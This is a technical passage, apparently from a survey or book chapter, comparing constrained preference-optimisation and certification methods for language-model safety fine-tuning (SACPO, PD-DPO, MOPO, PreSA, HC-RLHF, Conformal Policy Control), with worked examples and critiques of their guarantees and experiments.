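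Wei and colleagues also trained two newer models at fixed values of λ. They scored the responses with the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models, defining harmlessness as the negative of the cost. SafeDPO, a rival method, trains only one model.

| Method | Llama3-8B harmlessness | Llama3-8B helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B harmlessness | Qwen2.5-7B helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
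| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-DPO seems to beat SACPO by a wide margin on Llama3-8B, but the objective can't explain the gap because both methods minimised the same loss. SACPO's settings of β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025 give a multiplier of λ = 4, only slightly larger than PD-DPO's. However, SACPO used batches of 32 pairs and PD-DPO used batches of 8, so on the same number of processors SACPO made only a quarter as many updates in its single pass through the data. Each result also comes from one training run, and the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts.

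Two further tests are less informative than they appear. Raising the upper limit on λ from 5 to 30 had no effect because λ never reached 5. Cutting the helpfulness data to 1%, or about 270 comparisons, lowered helpfulness only from 0.14 to −0.69 on Alpaca-7B. But this test used λ = 3, where the safety labels have most of the influence, so helpfulness data probably matters more at smaller λ.

### PD-IPO: constraining a preference probability

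PD-IPO, also by Wei and colleagues, drops the Bradley–Terry model. It scores a response by the probability that people prefer it to a random response from the reference policy, which is a version of the Borda count. Let a₁ be this probability for helpfulness and a_c the probability that people judge the response more harmful than a random reference response. The problem is then

maximise E_π[a₁] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E_π[a_c] ≤ κ.

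To protect a group, the trainer could instead require that its members prefer the new model's responses to the old model's with at least a set probability. Comparisons identify this probability directly, so the reward's missing zero is not a problem. A value of 0.5 means that people like the two models' responses equally often. In the two-response example with an even reference policy, the protected group prefers B to a response from the reference policy with probability 0.62, and A with probability 0.38. A policy that gives B 40% of the time scores 0.48, so a floor of 0.48 on this probability replaces the floor of 0.4 on reward.

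The disadvantage, as with pooled labels, is that strong preferences count only slightly more than weak ones. If B were worth 10 to the protected group instead of 1, its score would rise only from 0.62 to 0.75.

The score also depends on the reference policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. No set of rewards fits these preferences. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, each scores 0.5. If it gives B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A scores 0.57 and C scores 0.43, even though people's preferences are the same.

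The derivation follows PD-DPO's. For any two responses, the difference in log(π/π₀) under the best policy is the difference in a₁ − λa_c, divided by β. Subtracting this from the same quantity for the best unconstrained policy leaves λ/β times the difference in a_c. PD-IPO trains π so that this gap matches that value, minimising the squared error. It then raises λ if the estimated average of a_c is above κ and lowers it if below.

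The guarantee has the same form as before, except that the number of prompt–response pairs now appears only inside a logarithm. However, the algorithm needs many labels because it compares every response separately with many random alternatives. The experiments used 1,000 comparisons per response for each of two criteria. At that rate, 100 prompts with four responses each would need 800,000 labels, which an ordinary fixed dataset with one label per pair can't supply.

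PD-IPO's high scores in the table therefore don't show that it makes better use of the same data. The experiments also averaged log-probabilities over the tokens in each response, whereas the derivation uses the whole response's probability.

### MOPO: a lower bound for the second objective

MOPO, by Agnihotri and colleagues, also works with preference probabilities. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's responses on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, and requires the corresponding probability on every secondary objective to reach a threshold. Each comparison needs a label for every objective.

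Its most interesting feature is the treatment of estimation error. An error in the primary objective may do little harm if it leaves the ranking of responses intact, but an error in a secondary objective can make a policy look acceptable when it isn't. MOPO therefore replaces the estimated average with a pessimistic one, the lowest average that the data could give after a limited reweighting. If z_i is record i's contribution to the estimate and ε limits the reweighting, measured by KL divergence, the pessimistic value is

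max over χ ≥ 0 of −χ · log( average of exp(−z_i/χ) ) − χε.

Suppose half the records contribute 1 and half contribute 0. The ordinary estimate is 0.50, but the pessimistic estimate with ε = 0.02 is 0.40, so the policy would fail a floor of 0.45.

Agnihotri and colleagues' formula for the practical algorithm omits the minus sign inside the exponential. As written, it calculates the highest average that the reweighting allows, which is 0.60 in this example, so the policy would pass. Anyone implementing the method should use the original formula.

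At each step, the practical algorithm updates χ, then λ, then the language model. It trains the model to imitate the recorded responses, giving more weight to those that score well on a₁ + λa₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the preference probabilities for the two objectives. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference policy with a recent version of the trained policy. It also resets the thresholds to a fixed fraction of what a recent policy achieved.

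Moving thresholds are useful for exploring trade-offs but unsuitable for protecting a group. If each reset sets the threshold at 0.9 of the group's current score and the policy falls to the threshold each time, the group has 35% of its original score after ten resets. Guaranteeing the group a minimum score would require a fixed threshold.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on dialogue and summarisation with five language models, averaging over five runs and scoring responses with separate reward models. On Llama-3.1-8B, MOPO scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for PARM, a method that takes preference weights from the user. But on Mistral-7B, PARM scored higher for helpfulness, at 0.48 against 0.45, and the two tied on harmlessness at 0.47. With humour as a third objective, MOPO scored higher than PARM for helpfulness and humour but lower for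 harmlessness, at 0.17 against 0.23. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim on their conference poster that MOPO "consistently Pareto dominates baselines", meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Only one of these experiments directly tested a fixed constraint, a limit on response length, and the average length stayed within the required range. The researchers give no bound on how far a trained policy can fall below a threshold, and leave a rigorous analysis to future work. The reweighting limit ε doesn't provide such a bound, because they don't link it to the number of comparisons or to a confidence level.

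### PreSA: tasks with many steps

These methods treat a language model's whole response as one action. A robot or a simulated car takes hundreds of actions, each of which affects what happens next. If a learned cost model is too low by 0.01 at every step, the total is too low by 10 after 1,000 steps. Early mistakes can also take the agent into situations the data doesn't cover, where the model may be even less accurate. Gong and colleagues argue that these errors make Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models a poor basis for long control tasks.

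PreSA learns from preferences and safety labels on short segments of recorded behaviour. Each segment's score is the sum of log(π/π₀) over its steps, with later steps discounted. Training raises the scores of preferred segments, much as DPO does for responses. PreSA also uses the score to classify safety, treating a segment with an above-average score as probably safe. A constraint requires the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least δ, and training adjusts the multiplier that weights this constraint.

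The constraint isn't a limit on expected cost, and there is no general way to convert a chosen cost limit into a value of δ. In the two-response example, suppose each response is a one-step segment, A is labelled unsafe and B safe, and the two are equally common. With no extra scaling of the scores, δ = 0.45 then requires the policy to give B 40% of the time, and δ = 0.95 requires 99.7%.

Gong and colleagues prove that the classifier's average performance on the recorded segments will be close to its performance on new segments from the same source, and that the gap shrinks as the dataset grows. This doesn't prove their conclusion that a policy that is safe on the data will remain safe in use, because the trained policy produces its own segments, which may differ from the recorded ones.

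PreSA was still the safest method overall in the simulations among those that learned from this kind of feedback. The table of representative results covers 17 tasks, with 10,000 pairs of segments labelled by formula. PreSA exceeded the cost limit in three tasks, while an offline version of Safe RLHF exceeded it in 12. The improvement came with some loss of reward. In one group of tasks, PreSA's average reward was 0.28, compared with 0.53 for Safe RLHF, though Safe RLHF's average cost there was 1.71 times the limit.

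The right δ also varied by task. At δ = 0.85, one simulated vehicle stayed well within its cost limit, while another exceeded it by 13%. In a small driving test with real human labels, 85% of PreSA's behaviour was safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences and 63% for the Safe RLHF version. This result supports collecting safety labels separately, even when overall preferences already account for safety.

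### Choosing among the direct methods

SACPO is the most practical of these methods for a trainer with an ordinary fixed set of comparisons from two groups. It needs no extra labels, and the trainer can use its two models to estimate the change in the protected group's reward and correct λ. PD-DPO's multiplier update is worth adding if safety labels are available and the trained model stays close enough to the reference policy for the weights to be reliable.

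| Method | Labels it needs | Models it trains | How it sets λ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | Comparisons or good/bad labels from each group, on any prompts | Two | The trainer tries several values, or averages weights (P-SACPO) | Bounds that grow exponentially with the errors and depend on the unknown λ |
| PD-DPO | Comparisons for each criterion, plus safe/unsafe labels | One for the target population and one that it updates with λ | From the estimated cost | Bounds for a mixture of policies, too loose for language models |
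| PD-IPO | Many comparisons per response for each criterion | One for the primary objective and one that it updates with λ | From the estimated preference probability | Similar bounds, without the Bradley–Terry model |
| MOPO | A label for every objective on each pair | One | Together with the policy | None on constraint violation |
| PreSA | Preferences and safe/unsafe labels on segments of behaviour | One, after pretraining by imitation | Together with the policy | A bound on classifying new segments, not on cost |

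## Certifying that the constraint holds

Most of the methods described so far check whether a policy meets the floor using the same estimated reward they trained on, so a policy can pass the check while the protected group's true average reward is below the floor. A certificate is a bound, computed by the trainer from data, that holds with a stated probability, but not every certificate rules out a violation. With a floor of 0.4, a certificate that the group is at most 0.1 below its floor still allows an average reward of 0.3. Papers often describe such a bound as constraint satisfaction, although the term is accurate only for a guarantee of zero violation.

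### How far the group can fall short

Algorithm 1 of Latham and Moharrami raises the multiplier λ until the estimated reward meets the floor, and their Theorem 2 bounds the result. As before, ε₁ and ε₂ limit the errors in the target population's and the protected group's estimated rewards, for every prompt and response. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that the algorithm returns after T updates satisfies

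violation ≤ ε₂ + L·R / (T + 1),

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min{2ε₁, ε₁²/(2η)} + R·ε₂.

Here π* is the best policy that truly meets the floor, R is the upper end of the search interval for λ, and L is the curvature bound that sets the step size. The bound in the first line grows in proportion to ε₂, while SACPO's bound on the same shortfall grows exponentially with the errors.

The term L·R/(T + 1) accounts for the error from stopping early. In the two-response example with η = 1, L is 0.25 and R is 1.20, so 29 updates reduce the term to 0.01. The trainer can replace it with the estimated shortfall at the final λ, which the algorithm has already computed and which is usually much smaller. More computation does not reduce ε₂.

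The utility bound only limits how much worse π̂ can be than π*, and π̂ can score higher than π* by breaking the constraint. In the example, a policy that gives B 30% of the time has an objective of 0.618, compared with 0.580 for the best policy that meets the floor. It gains the extra 0.038 by leaving the protected group below the floor, so a high objective means little unless the trainer also reports the violation.

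In the abstract of their first version (April 2026), Latham and Moharrami claimed that their algorithm "ensures high-probability constraint satisfaction", and a table described the constraint as "Hard (Certified)". The theorem behind these claims only bounded the violation. It also applied to the Gibbs policy for the true rewards at the estimated multiplier, which no trainer can build because the true rewards are unknown. The September 2026 revision claims violation bounds instead, and they apply to the policy that the algorithm returns.

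The revised bound is also much tighter. In the first version, the optimisation term shrank only as 1/√T, and the reward error was multiplied by 1 + B(1 + R)/η, where B limits the length of the reward weights. With B = 1, R = 2 and η = 0.1, that factor is 31, so a reward error of 0.1 would allow a violation of 3.1, even though rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### Why the two reward errors count differently

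The utility bound depends on the square of the error in the target population's estimated reward, so a small error lowers utility very little. The algorithm returns the best policy for the estimated reward, and an objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy is nearly optimal.

Suppose there is no floor, η = 1, and the trainer scores A 0.1 too high and B 0.1 too low. The policy then gives A 77% of the time instead of 73%, which lowers the true objective by 0.0037. Doubling both errors raises the loss to 0.0137, almost four times as much. The bound on the loss is 0.005 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

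The proof uses the KL penalty. Let e be the true target reward minus the estimated one. Moving from π̂ to π* can gain at most E_π*[e] − E_π̂[e] from errors in the estimate, but it also lowers the estimated objective by η · KL(π* ‖ π̂). Whatever π* is, the difference between this gain and this cost is at most

η · log E_π̂[exp(e/η)] − E_π̂[e] ≤ ε₁²/(2η).

The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which applies because e lies between −ε₁ and ε₁. A small η weakens the penalty and therefore the protection it provides. Once ε₁ exceeds 4η, the alternative limit of 2ε₁ is lower, so the bound grows linearly in ε₁.

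The protected group gets no such benefit, because its constraint depends on the level of its reward. If the trainer scores both responses 0.1 too high, a policy that meets the estimated floor of 0.4 gives B only 30% of the time, and the group falls short by 0.1, the full size of the error. If the scores are too low, the group gets more than its floor requires, and the target population loses about λ for each unit of the excess. This loss is why ε₂ also appears in the utility bound.

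Latham and Moharrami also give a sharper version of the target-reward term that ignores any error shared by all responses to the same prompt. When η isn't very small, a trainer who can afford more labels will usually gain more by collecting them from the protected group.

### Raising the floor to rule out a violation

Latham and Moharrami's Algorithm 2 turns the bound into a guarantee of no violation by aiming above the floor:

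1. Raise the floor from J_min to J_min + ε₂.
2. If the policy at λ = 0 meets the raised floor according to the estimated reward, return it.
3. If no policy exceeds the raised floor according to the estimated reward, refuse to return one.
4. Otherwise, choose an interval for λ whose lower end misses the raised floor and whose upper end meets it. Test the midpoint, and keep the half with one end on each side of the floor.
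5. After T halvings, return the policy at the upper end.

Returning the upper end of the bisection interval avoids the slight shortfall that Algorithm 1 leaves. Bisection is also fast. In the example, ten halvings bring the policy within 0.001 of the raised floor.

By Theorem 3, the protected group gets a reward of at least J_min with probability at least 1 − δ, because the returned policy's estimated reward for that group is at least J_min + ε₂ and the true reward is at most ε₂ lower. The target population loses at most min{2ε₁, ε₁²/(2η)} + λ(2ε₂ + the overshoot). The bound includes 2ε₂ because the trainer has raised the floor by ε₂ and may also have underestimated the protected group's reward by ε₂.

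The next table shows how much is lost by using this margin in the two-response example at η = 1, assuming the estimates are exactly right but the trainer can't know this.

| ε₂ | Raised floor | λ | Probability of B | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.595 | 40% | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.405 | 60% | 0.380 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.386 | 80% | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | none | refuses | none |

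With ε₂ = 0.1, the certified policy gives each response half the time, as the model did before training. The margin eliminates all of the target population's potential gain from training. With ε₂ = 0.2, training leaves the target population worse off.

Achieving even an ε₂ of 0.1 takes about 3.9 million comparisons in the earlier example with ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, when the trainer uses constants that can be computed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the fitted weights imply an ε₂ of 232, so Algorithm 2 would not certify that the constraint holds.

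A less conservative margin is β · ‖E_π[φ]‖, where β is the confidence radius, φ is the feature vector, and the norm gives less weight to directions in which the comparisons varied more. The proofs show that the error in a policy's average reward is at most this amount, which is never larger than ε₂. The bound holds for all policies at once, so the trainer can use it to choose a policy.

Suppose the only feature is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the protected group's weight on it is known to within 0.1. The error in the group's average reward is then at most 0.1 times the probability of B. Giving B 44% of the time is enough to certify the floor of 0.4, and the objective is 0.549 instead of 0.500.

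Setting the floor relative to the reference policy reduces the margin further, because only the difference between the two policies' average features matters. If the group may lose at most 0.1 compared with the reference policy, the trainer can certify a policy that gives B 41% of the time, with an objective of 0.574. Relative floors are also easier to define from comparisons.

Simulations also suggest that the worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic for typical problems. Latham and Moharrami built an artificial problem with 100 prompts, ten responses to each and known rewards that were linear in the features. Over five random seeds, the true violation fell close to zero as the data grew to 3,000 comparisons. With that much data, the computable error limit for a problem with ten features would still be at its maximum of 2. But the simulation was built with the right features, and a trainer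 with real annotators can't confirm that theirs are right.

### Testing the finished model

Another approach is to train the model by any method and then test it on data that training never touched. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set out the general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

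Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the random dataset, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. The condition limits how often the algorithm produces an unacceptable solution across the datasets it might have received. The user chooses g and δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make the guarantee hold.

In one example, algorithms predicted university grades from entrance exams, using data on 43,303 students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a standard algorithm often proposed changes that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and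 it could find safe improvements with three to six months of data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, starts from Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models and has three stages.

**Splitting the data.** The trainer divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set, and keeps the safety set aside.

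**Training with a pessimistic constraint.** Instead of limiting the average cost to τ, HC-RLHF requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

An optimiser tries many policies on the same prompts, so the score of the one that looks safe may be partly due to luck. The extra term allows for this. The multiplier K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the safety set.

**Testing.** The trained model answers the m safety prompts and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF then computes a one-sided upper limit from Student's t-test,

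average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution. If the limit is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might fall back on the original model.

With 4,000 safety prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.10 above the average cost. If the threshold is zero, a model with an average cost of −0.2 would pass, but one with an average of −0.05 would not. The printed algorithm compares the upper limit with zero whatever τ is, so an implementation should subtract τ from the costs before testing.

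The method fails only if it returns a model whose true average cost is above τ. It returns a model only if the test's upper limit is at or below τ, so in a failure the upper limit is below the true average. This happens with probability at most δ because the model was fixed before the test. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition.

The t-test assumes that the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless a few answers have extreme costs. The researchers also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the costs lie within a known range. If that range were 40 units wide, the margin in the example would rise from 0.10 to 0.68.

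### What a passed test means

The probability δ applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing. Suppose training always produces a model just over the cost limit. At δ = 0.1, about 10% of runs would pass the test, and every model returned would be unsafe, yet the guarantee would hold. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean a model that passed has a 90% chance of being safe.

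Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If a developer trains ten such models and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Dividing δ by the number of planned attempts restores the overall guarantee but widens the margin.

The test accounts for the limited number of prompts and responses, but its most serious limitation is that it assumes the cost model's scores are correct. If the cost model consistently underrates some kind of harm, a larger safety set will only make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

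For HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms Safe RLHF uses to learn from safe and unsafe labels. Those terms fixed the zero point of the cost scale. Without them, adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. A certified average cost below zero is therefore weak evidence about whether people would call the responses harmful. Using Safe RLHF's full cost model would be a simple improvement.

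To test the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and a cost limit of zero. None of the 30 trials returned an unsafe model. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%, which is just enough to support the guaranteed maximum failure rate of 10%.

Every model in those trials also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad one. The pessimistic training constraint probably explains this. With 128 responses in a batch and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.5, so if the standard deviation is 5, the training target is an average cost 2.5 below the limit, although the test requires a margin of only 0.10. A more demanding experiment would use models whose average cost is slightly above the limit and count how many passed.

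A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, using 72,000 training prompts and one run for each cost limit.

| Cost limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This suggests that pessimistic training helps when the limit is strict, though one run per limit can't establish a failure rate. The certificate doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so a developer could run the same safety test on a Safe RLHF model. The test would probably have rejected the two Safe RLHF models that failed.

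The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' responses. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts each.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF won | Tied | Safe RLHF won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-3B, overall on safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
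| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety-related prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The advantage in helpfulness is clearer than the advantage in harmlessness, which chance could plausibly explain for either model alone. But a stricter constraint can't raise the highest reward a policy could achieve, so something else must have contributed to the gain in helpfulness. HC-RLHF was trained with a variant of REINFORCE that compares several responses to the same prompt, while the original Safe RLHF used PPO, and this difference may account for part of the gain.

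### A guarantee about the optimiser alone

The word "certifiable" can also refer to a much narrower result. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and penalise the average cost only when it exceeds its limit d:

maximise average reward − λ · max{average cost − d, 0}.

Penalizing only the group's shortfall lets the trainer use any sufficiently large multiplier instead of having to find the exact one. In the two-response example, an ordinary weighted sum produces B 40% of the time only if λ is 0.595. With the shortfall penalty, any λ of 0.595 or more leads to the same policy, because raising the probability of B beyond 40% brings no further benefit.

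Pandit and colleagues' theorem states that the best policy for this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The threshold should be 2R_max/ε, because two policies' average rewards can differ by 2R_max. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy and that the cost model is right, and it doesn't account for limited data. In their experiments, the researchers chose a moderate λ without using R_max, so they didn't check whether it met the theorem's condition.

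Pandit and colleagues' criticism of cost models is more useful here. Labelling k responses gives k safe-or-unsafe labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can dominate training. In their example with five responses, this pushes a safe response's cost above zero. They instead train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels, and report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. A held-out test based on such a classifier would at least have a meaningful threshold, but its certificate would not cover cases where the classifier and humans disagree.

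### Using people's labels to limit the policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid a learned cost if someone has already labelled the losses on responses from a safe policy. Conformal methods use such past observations to set a threshold with a guarantee for new cases. Here the threshold limits how far a newly trained policy π may depart from the safe one, π₀:

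π_β(a | x) ∝ min{ π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) }.

When β is very small, π_β is the safe policy, and when β is very large, it is the newly trained one. The system can sample from π_β by drawing responses from one of the two policies and rejecting some, so changing the risk limit doesn't require retraining.

In the two-response example, suppose the protected group's loss is 1 for each A and 0 for each B. A floor of 0.4 corresponds to an expected loss of at most α = 0.6. The safe policy gives each response with probability 0.5, and the policy trained at η = 0.5 gives A with probability 0.88. With β = 0.36, clipping reduces A's value to 0.18 and leaves B's at 0.12. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4.

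A trainer who doesn't know the true losses chooses β from the labelled responses. The trainer weights each response by how much more likely π_β is to give it than the policy that produced it. The trainer then adds one imaginary response with the largest possible loss and raises β from its smallest value, stopping before the weighted average loss exceeds α. The search starts from the smallest β, which is the safe end, because the loss may rise and fall as β changes, and a search from the other end could stop too early.

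With 100 labelled responses, half of them A, adding the imaginary response as a precaution raises the probability of B only from 40% to 40.5%. But the guarantee holds only on average over the labelled samples a trainer might have drawn. About 3% of samples would contain 40 or fewer As, and with exactly 40 the method would allow a policy that gives B only 31% of the time. HC-RLHF's guarantee, by contrast, limits how often such failures occur.

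Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max{α, M − α} · ε,

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one labelled observation replaces another. With α = 0.6, M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.63. The theorem uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of training, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

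This approach suits an offline trainer who has the protected group's acceptability labels for the reference model's responses. Comparisons alone are not enough, and the reference model must already meet the limit. The approach can therefore prevent a tolerable model from becoming worse for a group, but if the reference model doesn't meet the limit for a group, the trainer needs another method. Rare responses that are missing from the labelled sample are also a problem, as they were for PD-DPO.

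The experiments don't yet include a conversational model trained for two groups. In the test closest to policy training for language, Prinster and colleagues used a model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences in an artificial biological design problem. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraint. Moderate limits reduced that share and slightly improved the best designs, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts. Their medical question-answering test filtered false claims out of existing answers and did not control a policy.

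Absolute judgements are also necessary when a trainer can collect new feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy tried during training is safe, and it takes the distance to each limit from absolute safety judgements, not preferences. An offline trainer can't use this method because it requires repeatedly running new policies to get feedback.

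### What each guarantee covers

In the table, reward error is the difference between the learned reward or cost and people's judgements. Sampling error comes from measuring a policy on a limited number of prompts and responses.

| Method | Guarantee | Reward error | Sampling error | Prompt shift | Individual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latham and Moharrami, Algorithm 1 | Violation of at most ε₂ plus an optimisation term, with probability 1 − δ | Covered if the reward is linear in the features | Not covered; assumes exact averages | Not covered | Not covered |
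| Latham and Moharrami, Algorithm 2 | No violation, with probability 1 − δ, or a refusal | Covered on the same condition | Not covered; assumes exact averages | Not covered | Not covered |
| HC-RLHF | At most a share δ of runs return a model over the cost limit | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | A small violation at the exact optimum | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
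| Conformal Policy Control | Expected loss of at most α plus a stability term | Avoided if people label the losses | Covered on average over labelled samples | Not covered | Not covered |

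## Handling several constraints at once

A developer may want floors for several groups, or a floor for one group and a limit on harmfulness. Most of the theory for a single floor extends to this case, but the floors can conflict and the multipliers are harder to find.

### One multiplier for each floor

Suppose there are m protected groups or criteria, with rewards r₂ to r_{m+1} and floors J₂ to J_{m+1}. Each has its own multiplier, so the combined reward of a response is r₁ + Σ_k λ_k r_k. The best policy for fixed multipliers is still the Gibbs policy for the combined reward. Latham and Moharrami give the dual function and its derivatives:

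g(λ) = η · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − Σ_k λ_k J_k,

∂g/∂λ_k = E_{π_λ}[r_k] − J_k,

∂²g/∂λ_j∂λ_k = (1/η) · E_x[Cov_{π_λ}(r_j, r_k)].

The first derivative is group k's surplus over its floor. At the solution, only a group exactly at its floor can have a positive multiplier. This rule is called complementary slackness. *CAPO* (2026), which searches for system prompts that satisfy several constraints, uses it to identify the constraints that matter.

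The new terms are the covariances, which show how one group's multiplier affects another group's reward. The two-response example could include a second protected group, group A, which gets a reward of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. The original protected group is then group B. At η = 1, when the policy chooses response B 40% of the time, each group's reward has a variance of 0.24 and their covariance is −0.24. Raising group B's multiplier by 0.1 therefore raises its average reward by about 0.024 and lowers group A's by the same amount.

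Slater's condition becomes a joint one: a single policy must exceed every floor at once. If a policy π̃ exceeds floor k by ρ_k, the best multipliers satisfy

Σ_k ρ_k λ_k ≤ g(0) − J(π̃).

With floors of 0.4 for group B and 0.55 for group A, a policy that gives B 42.5% of the time exceeds both floors by 0.025, and the two multipliers add up to at most 2.3. If group A's floor is 0.59, both groups can exceed their floors at once by at most 0.005, and the limit on the multipliers' sum rises to 8.7. The trainer therefore has to search a wider range of multipliers when the floors are closer to conflicting.

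### What extra groups cost in data

The logarithm in the confidence radius becomes log((m + 1)/δ), because the trainer needs all m + 1 reward estimates to be accurate simultaneously. With ten features and δ = 0.05, going from one protected group to ten increases each group's error by only about 6% if every group labels every pair. If the developer instead divides a fixed number of labels equally among the groups, each group supplies far fewer labels, and its error becomes about 2.5 times as large.

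Each group's shortfall still depends only on the error in its own estimated reward, so a poor reward estimate for one group doesn't weaken the guarantees for the others. But every group's error adds to the target population's possible loss, which includes a term of about λ_k ε_k for each group k.

Safety margins can also create a conflict. Floors of 0.4 and 0.55 are compatible, but if each group's reward may be wrong by 0.03, a trainer who wants to rule out violations must aim for 0.43 and 0.58. No policy achieves both, because the two groups' rewards always add up to 1.

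### Floors that conflict

Suppose the floors are 0.4 for group B and 0.7 for group A. Either floor can be met alone. Group A's floor doesn't bind at η = 1, because the unconstrained policy gives A 73% of the time. Meeting both requires a total reward of 1.1, which no policy can provide.

Because the constraints conflict, the dual function g falls without limit. Raising both multipliers by 1 leaves the policy unchanged and lowers g by 0.1, however large they already are. Under gradient descent with equal steps, both multipliers keep rising while the policy settles at giving B 35% of the time, which leaves each group 0.05 short. Multipliers that keep rising while the shortfalls stay the same therefore suggest a conflict.

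A direct test is to find the policy that maximises the smallest surplus,

max over π of min over k of (E_π[r̂_k] − J_k).

This is a linear programme when each prompt has a short list of candidate responses. In the example the answer is −0.05. If the reward estimates are within 0.02 of the truth, the floors conflict. If the estimates are only within 0.1, the trainer can't tell whether the floors conflict and should report, as with a single floor, that it could not certify any policy. Latham and Moharrami point out that this report doesn't prove that the original problem is impossible.

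A developer who still wants to release a model has to let at least one group fall short. The developer can lower a floor openly, minimise the worst shortfall (which applies the max-min rule to surpluses instead of rewards), or penalise shortfalls. *Resilient* constrained learning, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes it, relaxes each constraint by an amount u_k and adds a penalty of (β/2) · Σ_k u_k². At the solution, u_k = λ_k/β. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains that the constraints are relaxed until the gain in the objective from relaxing them further equals the added penalty. The developer still has to choose β, which *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes as setting how heavily violations are penalised. If the original constraints are compatible, the method returns to them as β grows.

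| Response to the conflict | Probability of B | Group B's shortfall | Group A's shortfall | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower group B's floor to 0.3 | 30% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.618 |
| Lower group A's floor to 0.6 | 40% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.580 |
| Minimise the worst shortfall | 35% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.604 |
| Charge for squared shortfalls, β = 10 | 33% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.610 |
| Cap each multiplier at 2 | 30% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.618 |

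The last row is easy to choose by accident, since many algorithms cap their multipliers for technical reasons. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that a cap is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the shortfall, which tends to relax a few constraints a lot and leave the rest unchanged. In the example, the total shortfall is 0.1 for any policy that gives B between 30% and 40% of the time. The optimiser therefore picks whichever of these policies the target population likes best, and the whole shortfall falls on group B.

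### Who should decide

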